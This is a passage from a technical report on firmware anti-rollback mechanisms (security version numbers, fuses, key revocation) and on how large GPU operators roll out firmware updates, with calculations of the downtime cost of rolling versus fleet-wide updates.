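The stored version number is only as safe as the memory that holds it. *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, from the documentation for Trusted Firmware-M, open-source firmware used on Arm microcontrollers, discusses hardware that has no trusted counters. If the boot loader can't protect the anti-rollback mechanism from the firmware it loads, an attacker who remotely gains control of that firmware could replace it with an older, validly signed version.

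#### Lists of forbidden versions

ConnectX network cards use a list of forbidden firmware versions instead of a minimum version. NVIDIA explains that a card with secure firmware checks a new image's signature, confirms that the image is for the same device model and is itself secure firmware, and then checks its version against the list. The card makes these checks itself, whereas older cards rely on the update tool, so an attacker who controls the server could avoid the checks by using a different tool.

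A list can block a single bad release while allowing earlier ones, which a minimum can't do. But if a flaw affects twenty releases, the vendor has to list all twenty, whereas raising a minimum once would block them all. NVIDIA's description omits the list's capacity and who can change it. If the list is part of the firmware, an attacker might be able to install an older permitted version with a shorter list, and then a version that the newer list would have blocked.

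| Store | Capacity | Who can change it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer fuses | $N$ increases for $N$ steps | Trusted boot code, usually at the request of a signed image | No |
| Binary fuses | Values up to $2^N - 1$, normally written once | The manufacturer | No |
| Signed file of minimums (Jetson) | 128 increases, shared between components | Whoever signs the file | Only until the fuses require the newer file |
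| Counter in protected memory | Depends on its size, but usually large | Code with access to the memory | Only by getting around the memory's protection |
| Forbidden-version list (ConnectX) | Not published | Presumably NVIDIA | Possibly, by replacing the list |

### Who may raise the minimum

Because fuses are permanent, an attacker could use rollback protection against a device by raising the minimum SVN above that of every existing release, which would leave the device with no firmware it could run.

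Caliptra limits this risk by letting only the chip's permanent boot code burn these fuses, before any updatable firmware starts. The request has to come from a signed image, and the minimum it requests can't be higher than that image's SVN. On DRIVE computers, boot software can lock the fuses before the operating system starts, to prevent what NVIDIA calls "malicious over-ratcheting". The system's builder also has to opt in to field updates by burning a separate fuse, although only software enforces that choice.

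Caliptra's rollback protection for individual components is optional. If a component has no fuses assigned to it, the firmware logs a warning and skips that component's check, so a new component can work without individual protection. Several components can share one counter, which saves fuses but means they must all move to a new minimum together.

DRIVE uses a weaker check for some of its firmware, where the image compares its own version with the fuses after it starts. This relies on the old image to stop itself. A check by the loader is safer because it happens before the old image runs.

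### Revoking signing keys

If an attacker steals a vendor's signing key, the vendor has to revoke it, and devices then reject everything signed with that key, including good releases. Raising the minimum SVN doesn't help, because the attacker can sign images with a higher SVN.

Caliptra chips store a hash of the vendor's public keys in fuses that the manufacturer sets in the factory. Other fuses mark individual keys as revoked. CHIPS Alliance lists four revocation fuses for conventional ECDSA keys. A vendor can have at most four of these keys, so it can replace a compromised one up to three times.

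Some manufacturers also use key revocation as their normal rollback protection. Intel's *AN 933* explains that each signing key for a Stratix 10 FPGA can have a cancellation ID with a matching fuse. Burning the fuse blocks everything that depends on that key. Intel's keys and the owner's keys have separate fuses, so cancelling one party's keys doesn't use up the other party's fuses.

Regenscheid points out a trade-off in how devices store their keys. If the vendor can update the stored keys, it can recover from a theft, but an attacker has more opportunity to tamper with them. Permanent keys are harder to tamper with, but the design has to allow for a leaked key in some other way, such as spare keys.

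#### Post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge ECDSA signatures, which would also let an attacker bypass anti-rollback by signing old code with a new SVN. Caliptra's specification therefore pairs ECDSA with either LMS or ML-DSA, signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

Older hardware can't always add post-quantum signature checks. The fused hash in a Caliptra chip covers both the ECDSA keys and the post-quantum keys, and the code that checks signatures is in permanent memory. If a chip left the factory with only ECDSA keys, or with boot code that supports only ECDSA, new firmware can't add a post-quantum check at the first boot stage. The owner would have to rely on another chip to make the check, or replace the hardware.

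Caliptra 1.0 dates from March 2024 and version 2.0 from July 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2024). A CHIPS Alliance (2025) presentation lists ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm, among the security features of 2.0. GPUs stay in use for years, so fleets will probably contain chips with and without post-quantum checks for a long time.

Caliptra has four revocation fuses for ML-DSA keys and 32 for LMS keys. It has more spare LMS keys probably because each one can sign only a limited number of images. Caliptra can normally update its own firmware while the chip is running, but the update fails if the new image uses a different vendor key, so changing keys requires a restart.

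### A worked example

Suppose a component has a minimum SVN of 3. Release 22 has a serious flaw, and the vendor fixes it in release 23, which has SVN 4.

| Image | SVN | Signature | With a minimum of 3 | With a minimum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 20 | 2 | Valid | Refused | Refused |
| Release 21 | 3 | Valid | Boots | Refused |
| Release 22 (flawed) | 3 | Valid | Boots | Refused |
| Release 23 (fixed) | 4 | Valid | Boots | Boots |
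| Release 23, altered by an attacker | 4 | Invalid | Refused | Refused |

Installing release 23 fixes the flaw, but an attacker can still reinstall release 22 until the fourth fuse is burned. Burning that fuse also blocks release 21, even if the flaw first appeared in release 22, because releases 21 and 22 share a security version number (SVN).

The timing matters on a device with two slots because, after the first boot of release 23, the spare slot still contains release 22 until the background copy replaces it.

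| Stage | SVN in active slot | SVN in spare slot | Minimum | If the active image fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3 | 3 | 3 | Spare boots |
| First boot of release 23 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Spare boots, with the flaw |
| Operator raises the minimum too early | 4 | 3 | 4 | Neither slot boots |
| Background copy finishes first | 4 | 4 | 3 | Spare boots |
| Operator then raises the minimum | 4 | 4 | 4 | Spare boots |

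In the third row, the device works normally as long as the active image is intact. If a power failure or a bad write damages that image, the spare copy can't replace it because the spare's SVN is too low. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, a background copy takes a few minutes. A script that updates, restarts and immediately raises the minimum SVN could therefore leave thousands of devices without a usable spare for that long, or longer if a copy fails.

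The safe rule is

$$\text{SVN}_{\text{min}} \le \min(\text{SVN}_{\text{active}}, \text{SVN}_{\text{spare}})$$

DRIVE and Jetson apply this rule automatically by comparing the SVNs of the images in both slots and raising the minimum only to the lower one. With SVNs of 4 and 3, the minimum stays at 3. Revoking a key requires the same caution because the spare slot may contain an image signed with it.

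### What NVIDIA's data-centre manuals document

An ERoT in an NVLink switch tray can report 64 measurements. Several of them concern rollback:

| What the ERoT reports | Number for the ERoT itself | Number for the component it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the anti-rollback fuses | 14 | 16 |
| Hash of the key-revocation fuses | 15 | 17 |
| SVN in the active slot | – | 18 |
| SVN in the spare slot | – | 19 |

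The ERoT and its component have separate fuses, so NVIDIA can block old BMC firmware, for example, without affecting the ERoT's firmware. The ERoT also needs rollback protection, because an attacker who rolled it back to a flawed version might bypass the component's minimum firmware version.

Numbers 18 and 19 help an operator follow the safe rule because they give the SVNs of both images. The fuse measurements are hashes, so an attestation system can compare them with NVIDIA's reference values but can't read the minimum SVN from them.

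The administrator can query the switch's BMC for the MinimumSecurityVersion, the lowest security version that can be installed, of the BMC, the main processor, the FPGA and each of the two NVSwitches. The list doesn't include the CPLDs, and their updates don't go through an ERoT either, so these minimums provide no documented protection against old CPLD firmware.

The BMC's response also includes two actions, UpdateMinimumSecurityVersion and RevokeKeys. The manual explains how to read the minimum, but gives no instructions for raising it or for a setting that permits irreversible changes. Its entry on the minimum also does not mention a check of the spare slot like the one on Jetson. An operator should therefore wait until the background copy status reads "Completed" and confirm the spare slot's SVN before using either action.

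In the sample answer, the BMC firmware uses key set 25, and the device allows keys 25 to 31 and lists the other 57 of its 64 key positions as revoked. Some of those positions may belong to other products or may never have had a production key, so the list doesn't mean that NVIDIA has lost 57 keys.

#### The Hopper 1.8.0 rule

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for operators who use Secure AI. Secure AI is NVIDIA's name for confidential computing on its GPUs, which protects a customer's data and model even from the people who run the server.

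The rule makes sense for this use because someone who rents a protected GPU has to consider that the server's administrator might install old firmware with a known flaw to read the data. A limit that the administrator could override would offer little protection against this.

But "not supported" may mean that the hardware blocks the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. Fuses and SVNs don't appear in the matrix. The rule also covers only Secure AI, so it's unclear what happens on an ordinary training server. If both documents use the same numbering, the releases with the HMC flaw are all older than 1.7.1.

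#### ForceUpdate

The ForceUpdate setting described earlier allows firmware downgrades. To downgrade a DGX B200, the administrator turns the setting on, confirms that it is on, installs the older firmware, then turns the setting off and confirms that it is off. The setting applies to the BMC rather than to a single installation, so it stays on if the administrator forgets to turn it off.

ForceUpdate can't change a burned fuse, so an image below the hardware's minimum should still fail. But NVIDIA's downgrade instructions don't cover this case or include a step to check SVNs first. To find out whether a downgrade works, an operator would have to test it on a spare server, preferably with a recovery method ready. Researchers have tried old but validly signed images on other devices, with mixed results.

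### When to raise the minimum

MITRE's *MID-030*, an entry in a catalogue of defences for embedded devices, describes two ways to raise the minimum firmware version a device accepts. The device can raise it automatically once a newer image has loaded successfully, or wait for a separate command. Raising the minimum early blocks the old firmware sooner, but prevents the operator from returning to it if the new release is faulty.

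Raising the minimum SVN automatically leaves almost no time for an attack, but a successful boot reveals little about how firmware will behave during months of training. For example, the GB200 VBIOS fault described earlier appeared only after about 60 days of uptime, so no boot test would detect it. In another example, NVIDIA's Hopper matrix advises operators to use firmware 1.7.0 for one protected mode because GPUs could disappear during boot with 1.6.0. If the minimum has already gone up when such a fault appears, the operator has to wait for the vendor to issue a new release with an SVN at least as high.

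Waiting to raise the minimum version leaves patched servers open to rollback. Suppose an operator takes 90 days to update a fleet, which is Meta's target, and then watches for faults for another 60 days before raising the minimum. The first servers to receive the fix would remain open to rollback for 150 days. This is a smaller risk than leaving the flaw unpatched, since the attacker first needs enough access to install firmware. The risk is most serious when old firmware would let the attacker do something new, as with the HMC flaw.

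As a compromise, a vendor can use Caliptra's separate numbers to ship a fix with SVN 4 but leave the requested minimum at 3, then raise the minimum to 4 in a later release once operators have gained confidence in the new firmware. This works for individual components. For Caliptra's own firmware and the main list of the chip's firmware, the specification makes the minimum follow the image's SVN automatically. A vendor that wants a delay there has to release the fix with the old SVN first and increase the SVN in a second release, and the operator can only choose when to install that second release.

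Raising the minimum on a few nodes as a trial is also risky. If the new firmware proves faulty and the rest of the fleet goes back to release 22, the trial nodes can't do the same. They will differ from the others until the vendor supplies firmware that every node can run.

Replacement parts can cause the same problem. CHIPS Alliance specifies that the minimum stays with a device when it changes owner, so a replacement with a higher minimum may reject the version that the rest of the fleet uses. The operator then has to update the fleet, accept the difference or find another part.

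Regenscheid warns that a recovery policy tied to one firmware version may keep restoring the version that an attacker exploited. If operators raise the minimum version above that of the stored recovery image, a device with working rollback protection would refuse the image, which blocks the attack but also prevents recovery. Operators should therefore replace old recovery images before raising the minimum.

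## How operators say they update thousands of nodes

Vendor manuals cover one server or one rack. An operator with thousands of servers also has to decide which to update first, how many to take out of service at once, and what to do about servers that are running jobs. Several operators have described how they do this, but their accounts are selective. Most omit how often updates fail and how long a fix takes to reach the last server.

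### Meta's maintenance trains

Meta published the fullest description of a training fleet in a June 2024 post. At the time, it had dozens of AI clusters and planned to reach 600,000 GPUs within a year. It ran more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation, updated more than 50 components and used three tasks to verify hosts. Thousands of these jobs disrupted AI hosts every day.

According to Meta, a smaller operator can often stop a whole cluster and update everything in one maintenance window. Meta considered this too risky and impractical for its own fleet, so it uses what it calls maintenance trains. It takes a small group of servers out of production, installs every update that applies to them, puts them back and moves on to the next group. After the last group, the cycle starts again. Meta guarantees how long a full cycle takes but doesn't give the figure in its post. A slow update can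 take several cycles, so many updates are in progress at any time.

Each group is a maintenance domain, and Meta promises to keep all capacity outside one domain running around the clock. Smaller domains need less spare capacity but interrupt jobs more often. In a cluster of 1,000 nodes, for example, domains of 10 nodes take 1% of capacity offline at a time but could interrupt a cluster-wide job 100 times per cycle, while domains of 50 nodes take 5% offline and could interrupt it 20 times. The next section calculates this trade-off. Meta chose the domain sizes for AI capacity with the teams that run the jobs and says this significantly reduced the overhead, but it doesn't publish the sizes. Meta also lets some services avoid a train's interruptions where possible.

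While a maintenance train works through a cluster, the servers in it run different firmware versions. Meta accepts this for the lower layers, which can take hours to install or need a reboot. It keeps the job's own software, including the CUDA library, the same on every server, because restarting a job's container is quick. A new CUDA version may need a new driver on every server first, and Meta built extra tools for the rare updates that break compatibility. The approach depends on testing old and new firmware together, since mixing versions can itself cause faults.

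Meta's scheduler, OpsPlanner, keeps these operations from conflicting. If one team wants to update a host's firmware while another is about to repair the host, OpsPlanner schedules one operation after the other. It takes the host out of production and can keep it out until the required updates are installed. In 2024 it handled a million operations a day.

OpsPlanner also controls two reserves of spare capacity, one for planned maintenance and one for failures. If either runs out, the trains stop automatically. This protects running jobs, but a spate of hardware failures can then delay firmware fixes. Meta releases updates in phases and automatically removes a failing update from the trains. It can run emergency trains for urgent problems and take down a large part of the fleet at once for updates that break compatibility. Meta doesn't say in the post how fast an emergency train is.

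### How long a full round takes

In the summary of a later conference talk, Meta describes nearly a hundred AI clusters that receive rolling updates to drivers and firmware. It credits health checks developed with NVIDIA for making continuous updates possible. Its 2026 paper on predictable maintenance added the 90-day firmware target mentioned earlier.

The best evidence on whether Meta meets such a target comes from a different kind of server. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a network card that Meta designed and installed in hundreds of thousands of general-purpose servers. Maintenance trains took about 60 days at best to update 90% of these cards, and the slowest cards took more than 120 days. If the 90-day target applied to this card, the last servers were at least a month late.

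Most of the delay came from updating hosts by the sled, a removable tray that holds several of them. The trains could update a sled only if every host on it was healthy, so one host in repair prevented updates to the others. This kept 5–10% of the fleet from being updated. GB200 racks could have a similar problem on a larger scale, since switch maintenance there usually involves the whole rack.

Meta solved this by adding a second tool that works alongside the trains. An engineer starts a campaign by naming the new version and the hosts to update. The tool checks that the region has enough spare capacity and drains only the hosts that share a card. It uses the same installation code as the trains, so Meta doesn't have to maintain a second, less tested method. With this tool, one release reached 90% of the cards in about four weeks, compared with ten weeks for a release that used trains alone.

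An operator that buys its hardware may have to wait longer before a rollout can begin. Gupta and colleagues report that the vendor, the manufacturer and Meta spent 7 to 10 weeks validating firmware for Meta's purchased network cards, and that firmware bugs typically took about five months to resolve. They argue for designing cards in-house, so they have a reason to stress these delays, but GPU operators depend on their vendors in the same way.

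### One update from start to finish

None of these operators describes every step for a GPU server, but their accounts overlap enough to reconstruct the usual path.

Operators first need an inventory. Software on each of Meta's hosts records the network card's firmware version, the BIOS revision and other details every five minutes. It originally reported only the firmware in the active slot, so when engineers put an urgent fix in the spare slot, they couldn't see which hosts had it. Meta has since added the spare slot to its reports.

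The inventory also determines the upgrade path. For GB200 release 1.3.2, NVIDIA (2026) lists tested upgrades from 1.3.0 and 1.3.1 but not from 1.2.2, so a rack on 1.2.2 needs an extra step and more downtime.

Operators next try the firmware on a test group. Meta tests its network card firmware in a laboratory with several driver and kernel versions, first in short daily runs and then in weekly runs lasting several days. Qualifying a release takes about two weeks. The new tool can then install it on a small percentage of production hosts before the wider rollout. These tests catch faults that appear quickly, but a fault that develops slowly, such as the GB200 VBIOS fault described earlier, could go undetected in a four-week rollout.

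If the test group runs well after the update, the operator expands the rollout in stages. Microsoft applies maintenance that needs no reboot to one fault domain (a group of servers that could fail together) at a time, and stops if monitoring raises a health warning. It mostly finishes one part of a region before starting the next, although the last stages can overlap. Firmware that needs a reboot is harder to roll out in stages because each stage also has to wait for jobs to end.

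CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, says in its documentation that it first cordons a node to keep new jobs off it. It then waits for jobs that the customer hasn't marked as interruptible to finish, drains whatever is left and starts maintenance. A training job that runs for weeks can therefore delay maintenance for weeks. A program that keeps crashing and restarting still counts as running, so it can delay maintenance until someone deletes it or marks it as interruptible.

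Many operators use Kubernetes, which is open-source software, to assign jobs to servers. It introduced standard labels for draining and planned maintenance only in September 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026). Before that, providers had to use their own.

Once the node is empty, the operator installs the firmware. CoreWeave does this in a stage called Zap, which updates the GPU, PCIe retimers, BMC, BIOS and other components. The updates run in several passes with a short observation period between them, and usually take one to two hours in total. If an update fails or takes too long, automation takes no further action on the node until a person investigates.

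CoreWeave describes Zap for nodes that are entering the fleet or returning after a problem. Its lifecycle documentation has no separate procedure for updating a healthy node that a customer is using. But it lists preventative maintenance as a reason to remove a node from a customer's cluster, so a healthy node probably goes through the same stages.

#### Testing a node before it returns

After Zap, CoreWeave watches the node for hardware and network alerts, then tests it for 24 hours. A node that passes joins a pool of spares. According to CoreWeave, a node that needs the full set of tests takes about 48 hours to return to production. Installing the firmware therefore accounts for only a small part of the node's downtime.

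Other operators test for less time or only in some cases. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam's developers require a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that stresses the GPUs, CPU and connections between them. *Proactive prevention*, by Ketkar and abhijithmp, describes tests at Google Cloud that last from hours to several days and include training real models. Both accounts concern new and repaired machines, so a routine firmware update may get a shorter check. When a node only needs a reboot, CoreWeave returns it to the customer before running the verification test, and a new job can prevent that test from running.

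According to *Guard*, standard stress and communication tests mainly find hard failures, and a node can pass them and still be slow in a long training job. A node slightly slowed by a firmware update could therefore pass an ordinary health check. The paper's method runs a separate performance test on a suspect node before returning it to service.

The customer needs a replacement in the meantime. CoreWeave can deliver one from its spare pool before the old node leaves. Without that option, the customer may be a node short for 20 to 40 minutes. But spare hardware is expensive. Prabhudev and Ketkar of Google Cloud say in *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* that companies can end up buying 10–20% more than they need as a buffer. They don't explain where the figure comes from, and Google Cloud presents its own service as a way to avoid this cost.

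### Urgent fixes

Operators say much less about urgent security fixes than about routine updates. The nearest case with a timeline is a reliability fault in which firmware on Meta's network card silently corrupted memory on some servers. Meta took five weeks to reproduce the fault, write a fix and test it, and about six more to install the fix everywhere, partly because of two scheduled freezes on deployments. Engineers had already stopped the damage by taking the affected page of memory out of use. A security flaw in firmware may not have such a workaround.

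Google Cloud schedules routine maintenance on its large GPU machines at least 90 days apart and gives 90 days' notice, according to *Manage host events across compute instances*. For emergency maintenance, it gives seven days' notice to customers who have turned on early warnings and a few hours' notice to others. The nine reasons Google lists for emergency maintenance are all hardware or infrastructure errors, so a server that works but has vulnerable firmware doesn't clearly fit any of them. However, Google says it may occasionally do maintenance more often than every 90 days, so it could install a security fix sooner.

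CoreWeave makes a similar distinction. It removes a node immediately if a fault is fatal or severely slows the job, because waiting wouldn't help the customer. Vulnerable firmware does no visible harm until someone exploits it, so under these rules patching it would probably wait. Either company could make an exception, but customers can't tell from the documentation when it would.

The table compares what the operators have published. "Not described" means only that these accounts don't cover the point.

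| Operator | Unit of update | Test group | Check before return | Urgent fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Maintenance domain | Phased rollout, with a small share of production hosts first for its own network card | Host verification and required updates | Emergency trains |
| Google Cloud | One machine, or a group of reserved machines | Not described | Hours to several days for new or repaired machines | A few hours' or seven days' notice, for faults |
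| Oracle | All hosts, GPUs and switches in one NVLink group | Not described | Oracle may run its own validation jobs | Not described |
| CoreWeave | One node | Not described | About 48 hours for the full tests, but no wait after a simple reboot | Immediate removal for severe faults |
| Microsoft | One fault domain, if no reboot is needed | Not described | Health signals during the rollout | Not described |

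None of these operators gives the share of firmware updates that fail on GPU servers, and only Meta's network card paper gives how long updates take to spread across the fleet. The figures they publish are usually broader. For example, *Operational Excellence In AI Infrastructure Fleets* (Bhimanadhuni, Maddukuri and Mehendale, 2025) reports that more than 95% of nodes are in service in Microsoft's very large fleets. That could leave almost 500 nodes out of service in a fleet of 10,000, and the figure doesn't separate nodes that are out for firmware updates from those out for repairs.

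Microsoft and its partners are also working on "impactless" updates, which would change a CPU's firmware without interrupting its work. These would make urgent fixes much easier, but the specification covers CPUs, so updating the GPU tray would still require downtime.

### What fleet software automates

NVIDIA has extended its update tool, nvfwupd, to racks of its newer Vera Rubin chips and to power shelves from three manufacturers. Across a whole fleet, NVIDIA's Base Command Manager runs the updates and its Mission Control finds wrong firmware versions, as described earlier.

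These functions cover the inventory, installation and version check, but not the decision about how many nodes can be out at once and which jobs can stop. That decision requires a scheduler with information about jobs and spare capacity, and large operators have tended to write their own. Meta uses OpsPlanner. CoreWeave uses two lifecycle controllers in a service that SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* identifies as CoreWeave Mission Control, which is separate from NVIDIA's product of the same name. Beam's developers also built their own system, although they cite four existing tools for monitoring and repairing nodes.

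AMD's *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* describes a tool that automates tests of the GPUs, the network cards and their firmware, and the links between nodes. A node has to pass each phase of testing before it can start the next. After each phase, the tool labels the node with the result, and the scheduler can use the labels to keep failed nodes out of production. The tests run in a temporary cluster so that they can't disturb real jobs.

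Operators that buy from several vendors have to connect all this software to different update methods. Microsoft is working with AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Meta and NVIDIA to standardise these methods through the Open Compute Project. Bhimanadhuni and colleagues say that standard processes and compliance tests have cut the work of adding a new hardware model by more than 70%. They don't say whether updates to existing servers have become faster or more reliable.

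### Who updates what on rented servers

When a company rents a cluster, the cloud provider usually installs the firmware, while the tenant controls the jobs and may also supply the operating system image and drivers. The two must coordinate for an update to go smoothly, because the provider needs a server with no jobs running and only the tenant knows when stopping a job would do the least harm.

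Google Cloud stops a GPU machine during maintenance but keeps the data on its local drives. The tenant can wait for the scheduled date or start maintenance earlier, for example just after saving a checkpoint. Google Cloud's *Manage host events across reservations* explains that a tenant with reserved capacity can start with unused machines, then do those with running jobs. Some reservations have one maintenance window for a whole group of machines, while others have a separate time for each machine. A single window is probably better for a large synchronous job, since separate times could interrupt it repeatedly.

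Tenants learn when maintenance will happen, but little about what will change. Google's reason codes for routine work mean only "planned infrastructure maintenance" or "planned network maintenance". If a job slows down afterwards, the tenant may not know whether new firmware could be the cause.

Oracle gives tenants more information and control. Oracle's *GPU Memory Fabric Firmware Pinning* describes how a tenant can list the available firmware bundles, see which one is installed and choose another. A bundle applies to all the hosts, GPUs and NVLink switches in a group, which keeps their versions compatible. Oracle can't change the firmware until all the tenant's clusters in the group have ended. Once the group is free and the tenant has chosen a bundle, the update starts within about 15 to 30 minutes, and nobody can cancel it.

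The tenant's choice overrides the version Oracle's automation would install. This is useful for a team that wants stable firmware during a long training run, but the team also keeps any security flaws in the old bundle. Oracle could presumably stop offering a vulnerable bundle, but it doesn't explain what would happen to a tenant who had already chosen that bundle.

CoreWeave's tenants can influence the timing of updates by labelling their jobs. CoreWeave also records on each cordoned node why it is unavailable, so tenants can distinguish planned maintenance from a fault. But cordoned nodes still count towards the size of a tenant's cluster, so the cluster can look complete even when no node can accept new jobs.

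Large tenants have learned not to assume that rented servers are identical. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026) draws on two years of running fleets that NVIDIA rents, and warns of differences in hardware and of "invisible" states in the underlying infrastructure. Belotti and Chang (2025) work for Modal, which rents more than 20,000 GPUs from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They found significant differences in performance and reliability between the four clouds. Modal therefore tests each type of machine before using it and checks every machine when it boots.

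Such checks can reveal a bad machine, but a tenant without access to the firmware can't repair it. On Google Cloud, the tenant can report the host as faulty, and Google then schedules maintenance for the machines running on it.

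## Calculating the cost of downtime

None of these operators publishes how much computing time it loses to a firmware update. The estimates below are original calculations for a hypothetical fleet of 2,048 DGX H100 nodes, or 16,384 GPUs. They use the durations in NVIDIA's manuals and rental prices from late 2026. Some inputs, such as the time to drain a node, are assumptions.

### The direct cost

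By NVIDIA's published times, installing firmware on both trays of one node takes about 80 minutes. For the whole fleet, that is

$$2{,}048 \times 8 \times \frac{80}{60} \approx 21{,}800 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices per GPU-hour for mid-October: $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and a median advertised rate of $3.53. The transaction price is the better guide to what the time is worth, and it is close to the $2.82 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The installation time costs about $60,000 at the transaction price and $77,000 at the advertised rate. The newer B200 takes almost the same time to update but rents for more, $3.68 in SemiAnalysis' index, so the installation time for the same number of B200s would cost about $80,000.

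The dollar figures here are proportional to the GPU rental price, which could soon change. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that rental prices rose during 2026 while the price of AI output fell, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. The shares of capacity don't depend on the rental price.

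Installation is only part of the time a node is out of service:

| What the total includes | Hours per node | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on both trays | 1.33 | 21,800 | $60,000 |
| Plus network cards and resets | 2.40 | 39,300 | $108,000 |
| Plus 15 minutes to drain the node | 2.65 | 43,400 | $119,000 |
| Plus a 2.5-hour stress test | 5.15 | 84,400 | $231,000 |
| CoreWeave's full return to production instead | 48 | 786,000 | $2.2 million |

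The second row uses the upper end of the range from NVIDIA's manuals, and the stress test is the one Beam's developers require. Installing firmware on the trays accounts for about a quarter of the 5.15 hours and less than 3% of CoreWeave's 48 hours. An operator who wants to reduce downtime should therefore look at the tests before trying to speed up the installation.

### One outage or many

The simplest plan is to stop the whole fleet, update every node at once and restart. If the trays take 90 minutes to update (NVIDIA's rounded estimate) and the training job takes another 15 minutes to restart, the outage lasts 1.75 hours, or 0.24% of a 30-day month. With the network cards, draining and stress test included, it lasts 5.4 hours, or 0.75%.

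This assumes that the operator can cut power to every node remotely. Otherwise, technicians have to unplug 12,288 power supplies. At five minutes per server, that would take 20 people more than eight hours.

In a rolling update, the operator takes out one maintenance domain at a time. Let $N$ be the number of nodes, $d$ the fraction of them in one domain, $L$ the length of a full cycle in hours, and $R$ the hours lost each time a fleet-wide job restarts. The operator pays for this in two ways:

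- **Reserved capacity.** One domain is always out of production, which costs $dN$ nodes for $L$ hours, or $dNL$ node-hours.
- **Restarts.** There are $1/d$ domains. Each time the operator swaps an updated domain for the next one, all $N$ nodes lose $R$ hours, so the restarts cost $RN/d$ node-hours.

The total is

$$C(d) = dNL + \frac{RN}{d}$$

Larger domains increase the first term and reduce the second. This is the trade-off that Meta describes when it chooses its domains. The total is lowest where the derivative, $NL - RN/d^2$, is zero:

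$$d^* = \sqrt{\frac{R}{L}}, \qquad C(d^*) = 2N\sqrt{RL}$$

Dividing by the fleet's total capacity, $NL$, gives the cost as a share: $2\sqrt{R/L}$.

With $R = 0.25$ and $L = 720$, the best domain is about 1.9% of the fleet, or 38 nodes, and the cost is about 3.7% of capacity. The exact size isn't critical, because a domain half or twice that size raises the cost by only a quarter, to 4.7%.

The rolling plan costs about $1.2 million a month, roughly 15 times as much as the single 1.75-hour outage, which costs about $79,000. Half of the rolling plan's cost comes from restarting the job 54 times and half from the reserve, which is idle most of the time because each domain has 13.4 hours for an update that takes 1.5. If short jobs could fill the gaps, the rolling plan would cost about 2.1%, still far more than one outage.

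#### Which fleets can stop

A fleet that runs one large training job should normally stop once for each firmware update, because the job can't use a partly available fleet. The job's owner can also choose a convenient time, such as the gap between two training runs.

A shared fleet can't do this if its operator has promised customers that capacity will always be available. Rolling updates keep that promise but lose more compute time. The extra loss is smaller than the 3.7% suggests, because most jobs on a shared fleet use only some of its nodes, and updating a domain interrupts only the jobs running on it. If each job uses a fraction $j$ of the fleet and each domain fits inside one job, $jR$ replaces $R$ in the formula. For jobs of 128 nodes, $j$ is 1/16, so the best domain size falls to about 10 nodes and the loss falls to 0.9%.

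Rolling updates could cause even less downtime if operators timed them to coincide with restarts after unplanned failures. At the rate Salpekar and colleagues measured, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a job on 2,048 nodes would restart about 141 times a month anyway. An operator could keep an updated domain ready and swap it in at the next failure, which would avoid most of the 54 planned restarts. The scheduler would have to exchange dozens of nodes during a recovery without slowing it down.

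### Changing the assumptions

#### Restart time

The 15 minutes for a restart is a rough assumption, compared with at most 10 minutes in Salpekar and colleagues' much larger cluster. There, getting a new allocation of GPUs from Meta's internal cloud could take up to five minutes, though standby nodes largely avoid this wait. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

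Software makes a large difference to how long GPUs take to set up communication. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs using Meta's customised library.

Smaller jobs can restart faster. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a restart time of 88 seconds on 64 GPUs with an optimised checkpointing system, including 53 seconds spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint. Planned maintenance can avoid most of that repetition if the operator saves a checkpoint just before it starts. This can save much more time when checkpoints are infrequent. In *PHOENIX* (2026), a restart on 64 nodes took 150 seconds, but one simulated failure came 2,366 steps after the last checkpoint. At 2.08 seconds per step, the job would have had to repeat 82 minutes of work.

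| Restart time | Best domain | Nodes | Cost of a 30-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 0.8% | 16 | 1.5% |
| 10 minutes | 1.5% | 31 | 3.0% |
| 15 minutes | 1.9% | 38 | 3.7% |
| 1 hour | 3.7% | 76 | 7.5% |

The cost is proportional to the square root of the restart time, so restarting four times as fast only halves the cost. Even with a 2.5-minute restart, rolling updates cost about seven times as much as a single outage.

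#### Cycle length

| Cycle | Best domain | Share of capacity lost | Loss per cycle, in hours of the whole fleet | Average wait for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.9% | 7.7% | 13.0 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 1.9% | 3.7% | 26.8 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 1.1% | 2.2% | 46.5 | 45 days |

The cycle length that minimizes downtime losses depends on what the operator does between releases. If an operator runs its trains continuously, as Meta does, a longer cycle loses less because it restarts jobs less often. If an operator starts a rollout only when new firmware arrives, and returns the reserve to production afterwards, the relevant measure is the loss per cycle. A one-week rollout loses less than a third as much per cycle as a 90-day one and delivers the fix sooner, but it takes more nodes out at once and gives engineers less time to notice a fault before it spreads.

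The cycle also has to leave enough time for each domain. A 30-day cycle with 38-node domains allows enough time for the 5.15-hour procedure but not for CoreWeave's 48 hours. To allow 48 hours, the operator would have to take at least 6.7% of the fleet out of service at a time, and the loss would rise to 7.2%.

#### Jobs that continue with fewer nodes

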